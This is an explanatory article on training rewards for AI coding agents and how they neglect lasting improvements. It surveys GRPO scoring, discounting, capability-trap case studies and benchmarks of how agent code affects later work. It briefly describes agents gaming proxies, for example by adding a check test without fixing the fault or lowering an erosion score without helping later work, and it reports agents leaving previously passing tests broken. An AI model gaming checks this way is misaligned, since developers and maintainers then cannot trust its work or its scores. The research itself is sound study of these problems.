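# Rewarding AI agents for lasting improvements rather than success on single tasks

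## What a reward for one task leaves out

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and calling other software. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score nearly always reflects how the agent did on its current task, such as whether the tests passed or the answer was right.

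A good deal of useful work, such as repairing the cause of a recurring fault or writing down a procedure that other agents can reuse, helps with tasks that nobody has assigned yet. A *lasting improvement* is a change that makes later tasks go better than they would have without it. These changes are harder to reward than finished tasks because the benefit comes late and appears in the results of other work.

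### Basic terms

An *episode* is one bounded task, from the instruction to the reward. The *reward* is a number that represents how well the episode went. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities the network assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts those probabilities.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, and reinforcement learning tries to make it as large as possible on average. Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

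return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value with γ at 0.99, about 35% with γ at 0.9, and none with γ at 0. A "step" can be a single token, a command or a whole task, but from here on it means a whole task.

*Persistent state* is what an agent leaves behind for later episodes, such as code, notes, tools and stored skills. This kind of lasting improvement is impossible without it. Trainers who want to compare many attempts at one task usually start each attempt from the same saved copy of the environment and discard the copy afterwards. A repair made in that copy disappears with it, so no discount factor can make the repair worth the effort, even one that gives later rewards full weight.

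### Patch or repair

Suppose an agent looks after a company's software, and a nightly job has failed because of a fault in how the program reads dates. (The numbers here are invented.) The agent can patch the symptom in 10 minutes, but the fault will then recur in 30% of later tasks and take 10 minutes to patch each time, an average of 3 minutes per later task. Repairing the cause takes 40 minutes, 30 more than the patch, and the fault never comes back. The repair makes up the extra 30 minutes after 10 later tasks, and after 20 it has saved 30 minutes overall.

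Discounting moves the break-even point. With an unlimited run of later tasks, the savings are worth

3γ + 3γ² + 3γ³ + … = 3γ / (1 − γ)

minutes, and this exceeds the 30 minutes of extra work only if γ is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. At a discount factor of 0.95 the savings are worth 57 minutes, so the repair is clearly the better choice, although it now needs 15 tasks to pay for itself. At 0.9 they are worth 27 minutes, and the patch wins however long the software stays in use.

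A discount factor below 1 can represent the risk that a repair won't last, rather than impatience. If there is a 5% chance before each later task that the company retires the program or a rewrite removes the repair, the expected savings follow the same formula with γ at 0.95. The 10/11 threshold therefore also applies to durability, and the repair is worthwhile only if it has a better than 10 in 11 chance of surviving from each task to the next. Sometimes a patch is the right decision. Spending 40 minutes repairing a program due for deletion next week would be a waste, so a reward that always favoured deep repairs would also be wrong.

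If reward stops at the end of the episode, the discount factor between tasks is zero. The minutes saved on later tasks then count for nothing, while the extra 30 minutes of work still count in full if the reward depends on time. Trainers of language models often apply no discount within an episode, so the weight of a benefit drops from full to zero when the task ends.

### How GRPO scores the choice

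Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after its initial training. A program checks the model's result and returns a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. DeepSeek introduced one of the standard algorithms, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for a mathematics model. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

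The average does the job of a second neural network. In the older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, a "critic" network learns to predict how much reward to expect, and the trainer compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO drops the critic. The group's mean reward becomes the baseline, and, as *DeepDiver* (2025) describes it, outputs above the baseline get a positive *advantage* and the others a negative one. The advantage is how much better an action or attempt did than the average for the same situation. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, for attempt i with reward Rᵢ, it is

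Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the failing nightly job. Two patch the symptom and pass, one repairs the cause and passes, and one breaks something else and fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of +0.58, and the failing one gets −1.73. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the three passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing one. To limit the update, the algorithm clips the ratio between new and old probabilities and applies a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model.

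The patches and the repair receive the same reward. When the only reward comes at the end, GRPO also gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. Within the repair, the command that located the fault therefore gets the same advantage as the command that listed a directory. A variant called process supervision rewards intermediate steps separately.

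A reward for one task can do worse than treat patching and repairing the same. Suppose all four attempts pass, three by patching and one by repairing, and the developer tries different rewards.

| Reward | Each patch | Advantage | Repair | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minus the minutes spent in this episode | −10 | +0.58 | −40 | −1.73 |
| Minus the minutes spent in this episode and, on average, on the fault in the next 20 tasks | −70 | −0.58 | −40 | +1.73 |

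Under pass-or-fail rewards, all members of the group score the same, so the group provides no training signal. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the developer penalizes time within the episode, the repair gets −1.73, the same as the outright failure in the earlier group. The size of the overrun does not matter because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A repair that took 11 minutes would also get −1.73 against three patches that took 10 minutes each. Counting the next 20 tasks, as in the last row, reverses the signs. But this requires the repair to persist after its episode, and the time spent on later tasks is still unknown when the episode ends.

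Longer episodes capture some of these benefits, and the tasks that agents can finish have grown longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates from time to time, estimates the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The estimate for GPT-5, added in August 2025, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If the date fault would come up 20 times within one long task, repairing it early saves more work than it takes before the reward arrives, so ordinary training can reinforce the repair, but the same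 repair near the end of the task still earns nothing.

The tasks behind such figures are also designed to be self-contained and well specified, according to METR, with success criteria that a computer can check. That makes them fair to humans and agents who lack context, but a good score doesn't show what state the agent leaves the code base in for whoever works on it next. METR adds that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole rather than by an algorithm.

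### The capability trap

Firms make a similar mistake, even though their employees often know the repair would be worthwhile. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why companies rarely get lasting results from improvement methods that have been shown to work. The title is a remark by an engineer at a car company.

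In their model, output is the time people spend working multiplied by output per hour, which depends on the capability of the process. Improvement work builds up capability after a delay, while wear, neglect and outdated procedures erode it.

A manager whose output falls short of the target can have people work harder or improve the process. A working week that is 20% longer might give 20% more output, but only while the overtime lasts. A better process raises the output of every later hour. The improvement takes a few months to show for something fairly simple, such as the yield of machines in a job shop, and can take several years for product development. Attempts to improve the process can also fail, because people do not always find the root cause of a defect and new tools sometimes disappoint. Improvement also takes time away from production, so output dips first. In Repenning and Sterman's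 simulations, working harder improves performance at first but later worsens it, and improving the process does the reverse.

Organisations seldom have hours to spare, so the two responses compete for time. Under pressure, people skip maintenance, documentation and training, and output rises at once. Capability holds for a while. The patching agent has a similar grace period, since the task after a patch runs without the fault seven times in ten. Then the organisation's capability falls, the gap reopens wider than before, managers push harder, and people spend even less time on improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The same loop can also raise capability, because a better process frees time for further improvement, but in most of the organisations they studied it lowered capability.

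At an electronics assembly plant, supervisors spent all their time keeping the line running. They might discover a quality problem only after the line had made many defective parts, and by then they were too far behind schedule to look for the cause. At a car company, team leaders with a fixed quota refused to stop a line even when a fifth of what it made was scrap. The case closest to AI agents is a product development group that wanted a "bookshelf" of reusable designs and software, much like the skill libraries that some agents now write for themselves. Engineers finished their own projects sooner if they didn't write up their work for the bookshelf, and the effort largely failed.

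Repenning and Sterman argue that experience tends to teach managers to blame workers, because people look for causes close to their effects. Managers can see the worker next to a defective part, but not the maintenance that somebody cancelled last year. So they conclude that workers are slacking and put pressure on them. Suppose the shortfall is six hours of productive effort per person per week. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and take the other four from improvement and training. The manager sees a gain of six hours, overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold, and takes the result as proof that people had been holding back. When capability falls months later, the manager naturally concludes that they are slacking again.

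*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) gives the fullest evidence for this account. Repenning interviewed 56 people about two programmes led by the same executive in one division of an American car manufacturer. One cut the average manufacturing cycle from about fifteen days to less than one between 1988 and 1995, and saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The other aimed to raise the throughput of product development by 50% in two years, but missed most of its goals. According to the 2001 article, managers at a firm with that same target blamed the failure on undisciplined engineers, while the engineers said they had never had time to learn the new tools. The researchers picked the two programmes because they were extremes, and the interviews took place after both had ended, so the study is better evidence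 of how the trap works than of how common it is.

Evidence from two chemical and oil companies comes closer to testing the remedy. In 1991 Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team there built a model of the trap and turned it into a role-playing game that let staff experience the dip and the recovery in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. Repenning and Sterman describe no random assignment, so some of that difference may be because keener plants were more likely to adopt the programme.

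BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, and managers would have ended the programme if they had judged it by those results. The time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team took two weeks and $5,000 to stop butane from being wastefully burned, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years.

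The Lima team had plenty of skill, and a capable model may likewise be able to trace a fault to its source but learn not to from rewards like those in the table's second row. The comparison has limits. Managers misread evidence that was available to them, and a game could correct that. A training algorithm's calculation never includes the later tasks, so the remedy has to be a change in what the reward counts.

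Even a reward that counted later tasks would face a difficulty that Repenning raises in MIT Sloan's *Nelson Repenning, PhD ’96*, an interview about his 2025 book. When safety work succeeds, nothing happens, so it is the easiest thing to cut in a bad year, and the cut looks wise until something goes badly wrong. Measurements can also mislead. A plant that gets better at reporting near misses tends to have fewer accidents, but head office may call its managers to ask why safety has deteriorated.

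### Measuring, crediting and forecasting

Suppose the agent does make the repair, and the next 20 tasks go faster. The repair may not account for the whole speedup, because the tasks may have been easier or another agent may have upgraded a library in the same week. The developer wants to know the *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contribution. But nobody can observe how the same tasks would have gone if the agent had chosen the patch. Chance can also make a patch look as good as a repair. After a patch, there is about a one in six probability that the next five tasks all run without the fault.

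An accurate measurement of the effect is useful for training only if the developer rewards the actions that produced it. Working out which earlier actions those were is called *credit assignment*. By the time the twentieth task ends, the agent may have taken thousands of actions across many episodes. If the developer spreads a late reward over all of them, most of the credit goes to actions that had nothing to do with the date fault.

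The agent often has to choose between a patch and a repair before later results are known, and a developer may not want to hold up training until 20 more tasks have come in. Both then need a forecast, which has to rest on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. One candidate is whether the agent added a test that would catch the fault if it returned. But an agent can learn to add the test without making the repair, just as people learn to make their own indicators look good. At one of the firms in Repenning and Sterman's study, engineers overstated their progress so routinely that they called the weekly review meeting the "liars' club".

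## Measuring an agent's work by how later work goes

When an agent works on software, developers can estimate its counterfactual effect fairly directly, because they can copy the code. Take two copies of a program, one containing the agent's earlier work and one containing a reference version of that work, and give the same agent the same later task on each copy. Let Y be 1 if the later task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Over many such pairs,

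effect = average of (Y on the agent's work − Y on the reference version)

An effect of −0.05 means that five more of every hundred later tasks fail when they build on the agent's work. Both runs in this paired design use the same task, so its difficulty cancels out.

The meaning of the score depends on what the agent's work is compared with. For the nightly job, comparing the repaired program with the patched one would measure the value of choosing the repair over the patch. Comparing it with a copy that lacks the agent's work would measure the value of the whole contribution, and researchers test single skills this way. Two studies from 2026 instead use code by human developers as the reference, to measure whether an agent leaves a better or worse base for later work than a human would. An agent can do worse than a human on this measure and still improve the program.

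### Building on agent code and on human code

In June 2026, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, showed how to make such pairs from existing benchmarks. Their framework, CodeThread, starts from tasks in the style of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Each task comes with the code as it stood before the fix, the developers' fix and a set of tests. CodeThread turns it into a chain of two steps:

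1. The researchers empty out the functions that the task concerns, leaving only their names and signatures. A language model writes an issue that asks for the missing behaviour.
2. An agent fills in the functions. The project's original code serves as the human version of this step.
3. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes every test that passes both before and after the developers' fix, and fails every test that only the fix makes pass. The old behaviour must be back, and the agent must not have done the next task already.
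4. The agent gets the project's original issue, once on its own version and once on the human version, and the benchmark's tests decide whether it succeeded.

Patel and colleagues took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten languages, and ran each of four models once per task in each condition. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a model builds on its own code instead of human code. It covers only the tasks on which all four models passed the filter in step 3.

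| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Twelve of the sixteen entries are losses. The largest, 13.1 points, is for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer edits across several files. The other four entries come mostly from small sets of tasks. Only 16 FeatBench tasks passed the filter for all four models, so Claude's gain there is one task and GPT-5's loss is two. The percentages for SWE-Bench Multilingual imply a set of 32 tasks, so each entry in that row is a gain or loss of one task.

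The whole table covers only 406 tasks because the filter is strict. On SWE-Bench Verified, between 186 and 233 of 441 tasks passed it, depending on the model. The full set of runs gives a better estimate of the overall effect. Among about 2,500 pairs, Patel and colleagues found 454 in which only one version led to success, and in 64.3% of those it was the human version. This works out to an average loss of about 5 points in success rate. On the shared tasks, the average loss was largest for refactoring, at 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes.

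To find out why, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 of these pairs with complete data. They included four standard measures of how hard code is to maintain: cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function), cognitive complexity (which penalises nesting), Halstead volume (based on counts of operators and operands) and lines of code. None of the four, measured on the first step, helped predict which version would win.

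When the agent's first step changed how the function checked its inputs or handled errors, the odds that the second edit succeeded only on the human code were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent might silently substitute an empty value for a missing attribute where the human code raises an error. The odds were also higher on easier tasks, and when the second edit was longer on agent code than on human code, although a longer edit may be a result of the problem rather than its cause. All the features together explained little of the variation. A judge model traced the later failure to the changed behaviour in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

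### Broken code or awkward code

Earlier work can make later work harder either because the code is already broken or because it works but is awkward to build on. Pan, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026). Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode is a sequence of three real maintenance changes, and the agents never see the tests. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Each change starts in a fresh session, so only the code carries over.

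Before accepting an episode, Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' changes in order and checked that the tests from earlier events still passed, except for a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during the evaluation, the agent's code must be responsible. They ran five coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, with two models each, which gave 1,996 paired later events.

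Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own earlier work (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The loss averaged 4.0 points at the second event and 7.2 at the third. These losses are unlikely to be due to chance. At the first event, where both runs start from identical code, the success rate was 1.8 points higher in the run where agents went on to build on their own work.

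Pan and colleagues also used a stricter definition of success, which requires the tests from all earlier events to pass too. Under this definition, the loss is 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. Part of this loss follows from the definition, because an agent that inherits a failing test has to fix the fault to count as successful, even though it wasn't asked to and cannot see the test.

In 1,349 of the 1,996 later events, the agent's own code was already failing earlier tests when the event began, and only 1.9% of those events ended with every test passing. The success rate on the new task was also 7.6 points lower than on the developers' code. Some of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, which an agent could hardly guess from a short instruction. But even where the inherited code ran and gave wrong results, the success rate on the new task was 4.4 points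 lower.

The disadvantage nearly disappeared in the other 647 events, where the inherited code passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues removed the few events that earlier work had already solved or that they could not check, which left 619. By the stricter definition, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1, and they conclude that any disadvantage is at most half a point. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the estimate for the new task alone is a loss of 1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. A loss of 3 points, more than half the overall average loss, is still possible.

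One of their cases resembles the choice between patch and repair. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which lacks the `xrange` function the library used. The developer had defined a replacement for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the calls that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that event and the next. Later code from the project's history used `xrange` again, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version at the third event.

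The agent's fix was narrower, but the case also shows that human code has an advantage in both studies, because the developers wrote their later code and many of the tests to fit their own earlier choices. If they had inherited the agent's version, they would presumably have written something else.

### Why the two studies disagree

The raw losses are almost the same, about 5 and 5.6 points. The findings differ on what happens when the agent's earlier code passes its tests.

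| | Patel and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's earlier work | Refills emptied functions | Makes one or two maintenance changes (the developers' changed a median of 17 lines) |
| Filter | Passes existing tests and fails all tests for the next task | Passes all tests from earlier events, and next task not already solved |
| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
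| Average loss on the new task after the filter | About 5 points | 1.1 points (interval includes zero) |

The tests are probably a large part of the explanation. In CodeThread, an agent rewrites whole functions, and only the project's existing tests check its version. Those tests may never try a missing input, and changes to input checks and error handling were what predicted later failure. In SWE-Maintain, the agent usually makes a smaller change, and reviewers traced every hidden test to a requirement in the instruction, so there is less untested behaviour to get wrong. On this reading, much of the code that passed CodeThread's filter was broken in ways the tests missed. The two studies would then agree on much, since Pan and colleagues also found that none of the code properties they measured, including size and complexity, predicted when the code would hinder the next task.

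Later work also involves the agent's code more often in CodeThread, where the second step always concerns the functions the agent has just written. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later events are independent of the earlier ones, and 78 change no file that the developers' earlier patches changed. If agent code is awkward to edit, including events like these will make the measured effect smaller.

Both filters also distort the comparison. CodeThread discards any first step that passes one of the tests for the next task. When the next task is a bug fix, this removes versions in which the agent happened to avoid the bug, which would have helped most. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the selection. SWE-Maintain has the opposite bias, because its 647 events with sound inherited code are those where the agent had already done well. These events were also easier. Agents starting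 from the developers' code met the stricter definition in 54.3% of them, against 23.7% of the rest. If awkward code only matters on hard tasks, this comparison would miss its effect.

The models may matter as well. GPT-5 was hardly affected on the three SWE-bench benchmarks, and the models in SWE-Maintain are newer than any in CodeThread.

Some of the data needed to tell whether agent code is itself harder to extend may already exist. A judge model compared each first step in CodeThread with the human version and labelled about 364 of 2,517 as identical or different only in style. Only the human version led to success in 30 of those (8%), compared with 262 of the other 2,153 (12%). The 30 should be compared with the number of cases among the same 364 where only the agent's version led to success. If that number is also about 30, code that behaves the same is equally easy to build on. A stronger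 test would run the same models on both benchmarks, several times per task, and add tests that compare the agent's functions with the human ones on unusual inputs. If later work still succeeded less often with agent functions that matched the human ones in behaviour, that would be evidence that agent code is itself harder to extend.

### Long sequences without a reference version

Three events is a short history for software. Two benchmarks from March 2026 follow agents for longer, but they don't include a second run that starts from reference code.

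*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. An agent builds a program from scratch, then extends it at each checkpoint as the specification grows. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses its own design and has to build on it later. One problem begins with a search tool for Python files and later adds other languages, so an agent that hard-codes Python at the start has a lot to rewrite.

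Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none got through a problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of checkpoints, though stronger models have come out since. The share of checkpoints at which the program passed the tests of core features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Poor early design and harder specifications may each explain part of that decline, but with only one run per sequence, nobody can tell how much.

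Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, start from real projects. Each of their 100 tasks spans an average of 233 days and 71 commits of a project's history. One agent looks at the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, another changes the code to meet them, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds. A score a(cᵢ) records how far the code has come after round i, where 1 means that it passes as many tests as the developers' final version and negative values mean that it passes fewer than at the start. The benchmark's overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average:

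EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, with γ ≥ 1

This γ gives later rounds more weight, unlike a discount factor, which gives them less. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 over three rounds and another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The first agent ranks higher when γ is 1, they tie when γ is 2, and the second ranks higher when γ is above 2. Chen and colleagues found that models from some companies rose in the ranking as γ increased, while others fell.

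EvoScore still can't separate the value of good early work from the skill of the agent doing the later work, since an agent good at fixing bad code would also score well. The same study includes a simpler and more informative measure, which is how often a model broke at least one previously passing test. Most models did so in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided it in more than half. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that agents often hand over code with failing tests.

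### Does tidier code help?

A developer might hope to skip all these later runs and simply measure the code. Both long-sequence studies did measure it, and agent code came out badly. Orlanski and colleagues define structural erosion as the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function f gets a mass of

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC its lines of source code, and erosion is the fraction of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. On average erosion was twice as high in agent code as in 473 open-source repositories. It rose over time in 77% of agent runs, compared with 53% of the repositories. Chen and colleagues compared solved tasks with the developers' code and found that all 20 models did worse on an index of maintainability that includes complexity, although 15 did better on superficial style.

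Whether any of this harms later work is much less clear. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of sloppy habits, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it fully passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The instruction may have interfered with the model's work in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of whether tidier code helps. But it shows that a reward for low erosion could lower the erosion score without making later tasks go better.

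Trivedi and Schmitt ran a more controlled test in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (May 2026). They made six pairs of repositories with the same external behaviour but different tidiness by having agents either mess up a clean repository or clean up a messy one. They then wrote 33 tasks and ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times per task on each version of the repository, for 660 trials.

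The agent passed nearly the same share of tests on the cleaner code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). On the cleaner code, however, it used about 7% fewer input tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The reduction in input tokens was 10.7% for tasks that spanned several modules, but there was none for tasks centred on a single very complex piece of code, perhaps because splitting a huge function into helpers gives the agent more places to read.

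The saving is plausible, but the evidence for it is not very strong. The same task on the same code often cost more than twice as much in one trial as in another, and the cleaner code was cheaper to work on in only 16 of the 27 tasks where Trivedi and Schmitt expected a difference. Success rates were above 90%, so they could show little harm from messy code. Trivedi and Schmitt also both work at SonarSource, which makes the analyser that defines "clean" in the study. Even so, the result suggests that a measure of later work should count effort as well as success. A pass-or-fail comparison would give no credit for a tidy-up that saves 7% on every later task, even though that saving could be worth a lot over a program's life.

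### What a maintainer would accept

Human projects rely on a different check, in which a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) reads a change and decides whether to merge it, partly by imagining what it will be like to maintain. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a benchmark based on this decision, developed at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the grading criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the benchmark's previous version, the criteria cover whether the change behaves correctly, keeps existing features working, has a clean style and follows the project's own conventions. The benchmark also uses hidden tests.

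Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version. A change scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, and otherwise its score is a weighted total. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra had 42.8%.

This approach can catch things that the next two or three tasks would probably miss, such as a design that will cause trouble in a year. It is also much quicker, because nobody has to wait for later work. But its value depends on how well maintainers' criteria predict what happens later. Researchers could use the paired designs to check this. They could take changes with high and low FrontierCode scores, give agents the same later tasks on top of each, and see whether the high-scoring changes make a better base.

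A maintainer's criteria also take people into account, but in all the paired studies an agent does the later work. Patel and colleagues left out the condition in which a human builds on agent code because it would have required recruiting many developers. An agent that can search a whole repository in seconds may cope with duplicated code and 200-line functions that would exhaust a person, so the weak results for tidiness may not apply to human teams.

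The short horizon is a serious limit for measuring lasting improvements in particular. In the nightly-job example, the date fault recurs in 30% of later tasks, so there is a 49% chance that it won't come up in the next two, and a three-event episode would then show no difference between the patch and the repair. The paired studies don't show whether the losses they found keep growing over 10 or 20 tasks or level off.

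The design is harder to apply outside software because it needs a starting point that researchers can copy, a later task they can run twice and a result they can check. For example, an agent that reorganises a firm's supplier contracts changes the suppliers' behaviour as well as the files, and researchers can't return the suppliers to their earlier state.

### From measurement to reward

All the studies above evaluate finished models, and none trains a model on its measure. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (August 2026), Zhou, Hu and colleagues surveyed agents that learn from their own coding experience and found that evaluation still centres largely on the results of individual tasks. They recommend comparing updated and frozen agents under matched conditions on held-out tasks, which are test tasks that played no part in producing the update. This is the same paired design as before, except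 that the agent differs instead of the code.

A trainer using GRPO could turn this measure into a reward without running the later task on a reference version of the code. The trainer would start a group of attempts from the same code, run the same later task on top of each result, and reward each attempt by how that task goes. Subtracting the reference version's result would change every reward in the group by the same amount, which would have no effect because GRPO already subtracts the group's average.

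The results of later tasks are still noisy. If a later task succeeds 50% of the time on one version of the code and 60% on another, it takes nearly 400 runs on each to tell them apart reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). Training can average over many tasks, so it doesn't need that much certainty about any single change. But the average effects in these studies are about half the size of that 10-point difference, so a reward based on one later run would mostly reflect luck.

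## Estimating what one contribution changed

A stored skill is a short written procedure that an agent reads before or during a task. Trainers can test it more easily than a change to a program, because they can put it in the agent's context for one run and leave it out of the next. Without such a comparison, success after a change is weak evidence that the change helped.

As with the date repair, the later tasks may have been easier, or another change may have caused the improvement. Jarmak (2026) similarly warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a higher score can come from an easier test rather than a better system.

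Differences in task difficulty can make success rates very misleading. In *SpatialCraft*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that writes tips for itself while answering questions about 3D scenes. They found that the success rate of runs using a tip rose with how often an agent without any tips solved the same tasks. They discarded 155 tips after controlled comparisons, but 59 of those (38%) had success rates above the median, so a developer who went by success rates would have kept them.

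### Rollback reward

The most direct remedy is to run the same task with and without the change. Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* to train Skill-α, a small model that writes skills for a separate agent, GPT-4o. Skill-α reads the current skill and new evidence, such as part of a document or records of earlier runs. It then adds, rewrites, merges or deletes sections, or leaves the skill unchanged. GPT-4o attempts a test query with the old skill and again with the edited one.

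Training uses GRPO with eight candidate actions per group. Each candidate gets a *rollback reward*:

- 1 if it edits the skill and the edited version scores higher than the old one
- 1 if it leaves the skill alone and no valid edit in the group scores higher than the old version
- 0 otherwise

Without the second rule, the model could earn a reward only by changing something, even when the evidence contained nothing new.

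The table shows GPT-4o's success rates, in percent, on three benchmarks when it uses the finished skills. CL-Bench tests learning from documents, SpreadsheetBench tests spreadsheet work, and tau2-bench tests customer service.

| Version | CL-Bench | SpreadsheetBench | tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a skill | 8.6 | 18.0 | 33.3 |
| Skill-α | 10.4 | 27.5 | 55.8 |
| Reward for the edited skill's score alone | 3.7 | 17.0 | 46.7 |
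| No option to leave the skill alone | 9.6 | 22.0 | 53.3 |
| No merging or deleting | 4.7 | 20.0 | 39.2 |
| No reinforcement learning | 3.5 | 15.5 | 44.2 |

Skill-α beat the best competing skill-writing method by 3.1 points on CL-Bench and 6.7 on tau2-bench. The CL-Bench lead overstates its benefit, because all four competitors did worse than using no skill, which Skill-α beat by only 1.8 points. On tau2-bench, its gain over no skill is large, but judging by the percentages, there were about 100 test tasks, so its lead over the best competitor is about six tasks.

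When Shen and colleagues rewarded only the edited skill's score, they lost most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Subtracting the old skill's score would have made no difference under GRPO, but the rollback rule does more than subtract. On a pass-or-fail query that the old skill fails, edits get the same reward under both rules. When the old skill succeeds, every edit that does no damage earns the plain reward, while only leaving the skill alone earns the rollback reward. The rollback rule's advantage must therefore come from queries the old skill already passes and from the special reward for making no edit.

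The rollback reward ignores the size of a gain. On a task with 20 grading criteria, an edit that meets one more criterion earns the same as an edit that meets all of them, and a tie earns the same as a serious loss. For pass-or-fail queries, Shen and colleagues show that an edit's expected reward is

(1 − b) × e

where b is the probability of success with the old skill and e is the probability with the edited one. If b is 50%, an edit that raises success to 70% earns 0.35 on average, an edit that changes nothing earns 0.25, and one that lowers success to 40% earns 0.20. The order is right, so training can still favour the better edits, but a harmful edit sometimes gets paid.

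The reward for leaving a skill alone can also discourage useful edits. It averages at least b, so when the old skill succeeds half the time, even a perfect edit has no higher expected reward than no edit. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem on two of the benchmarks by drawing test queries from earlier runs that failed or only partly succeeded.

The test also comes immediately after the edit, on a query from the same source as the evidence. An edit can earn the full reward even if the next edit overwrites it or it interferes with other tasks a month later. The finished skills did help on held-out tasks, including some from a benchmark not used in training, so improvements on single queries can add up to a more lasting improvement. But the reward doesn't measure lasting use, and Shen and colleagues leave longer-horizon signals to future work. SAGE and SkillOS come closer to measuring lasting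 use because they train on sequences of related tasks.

### Withholding skills at random

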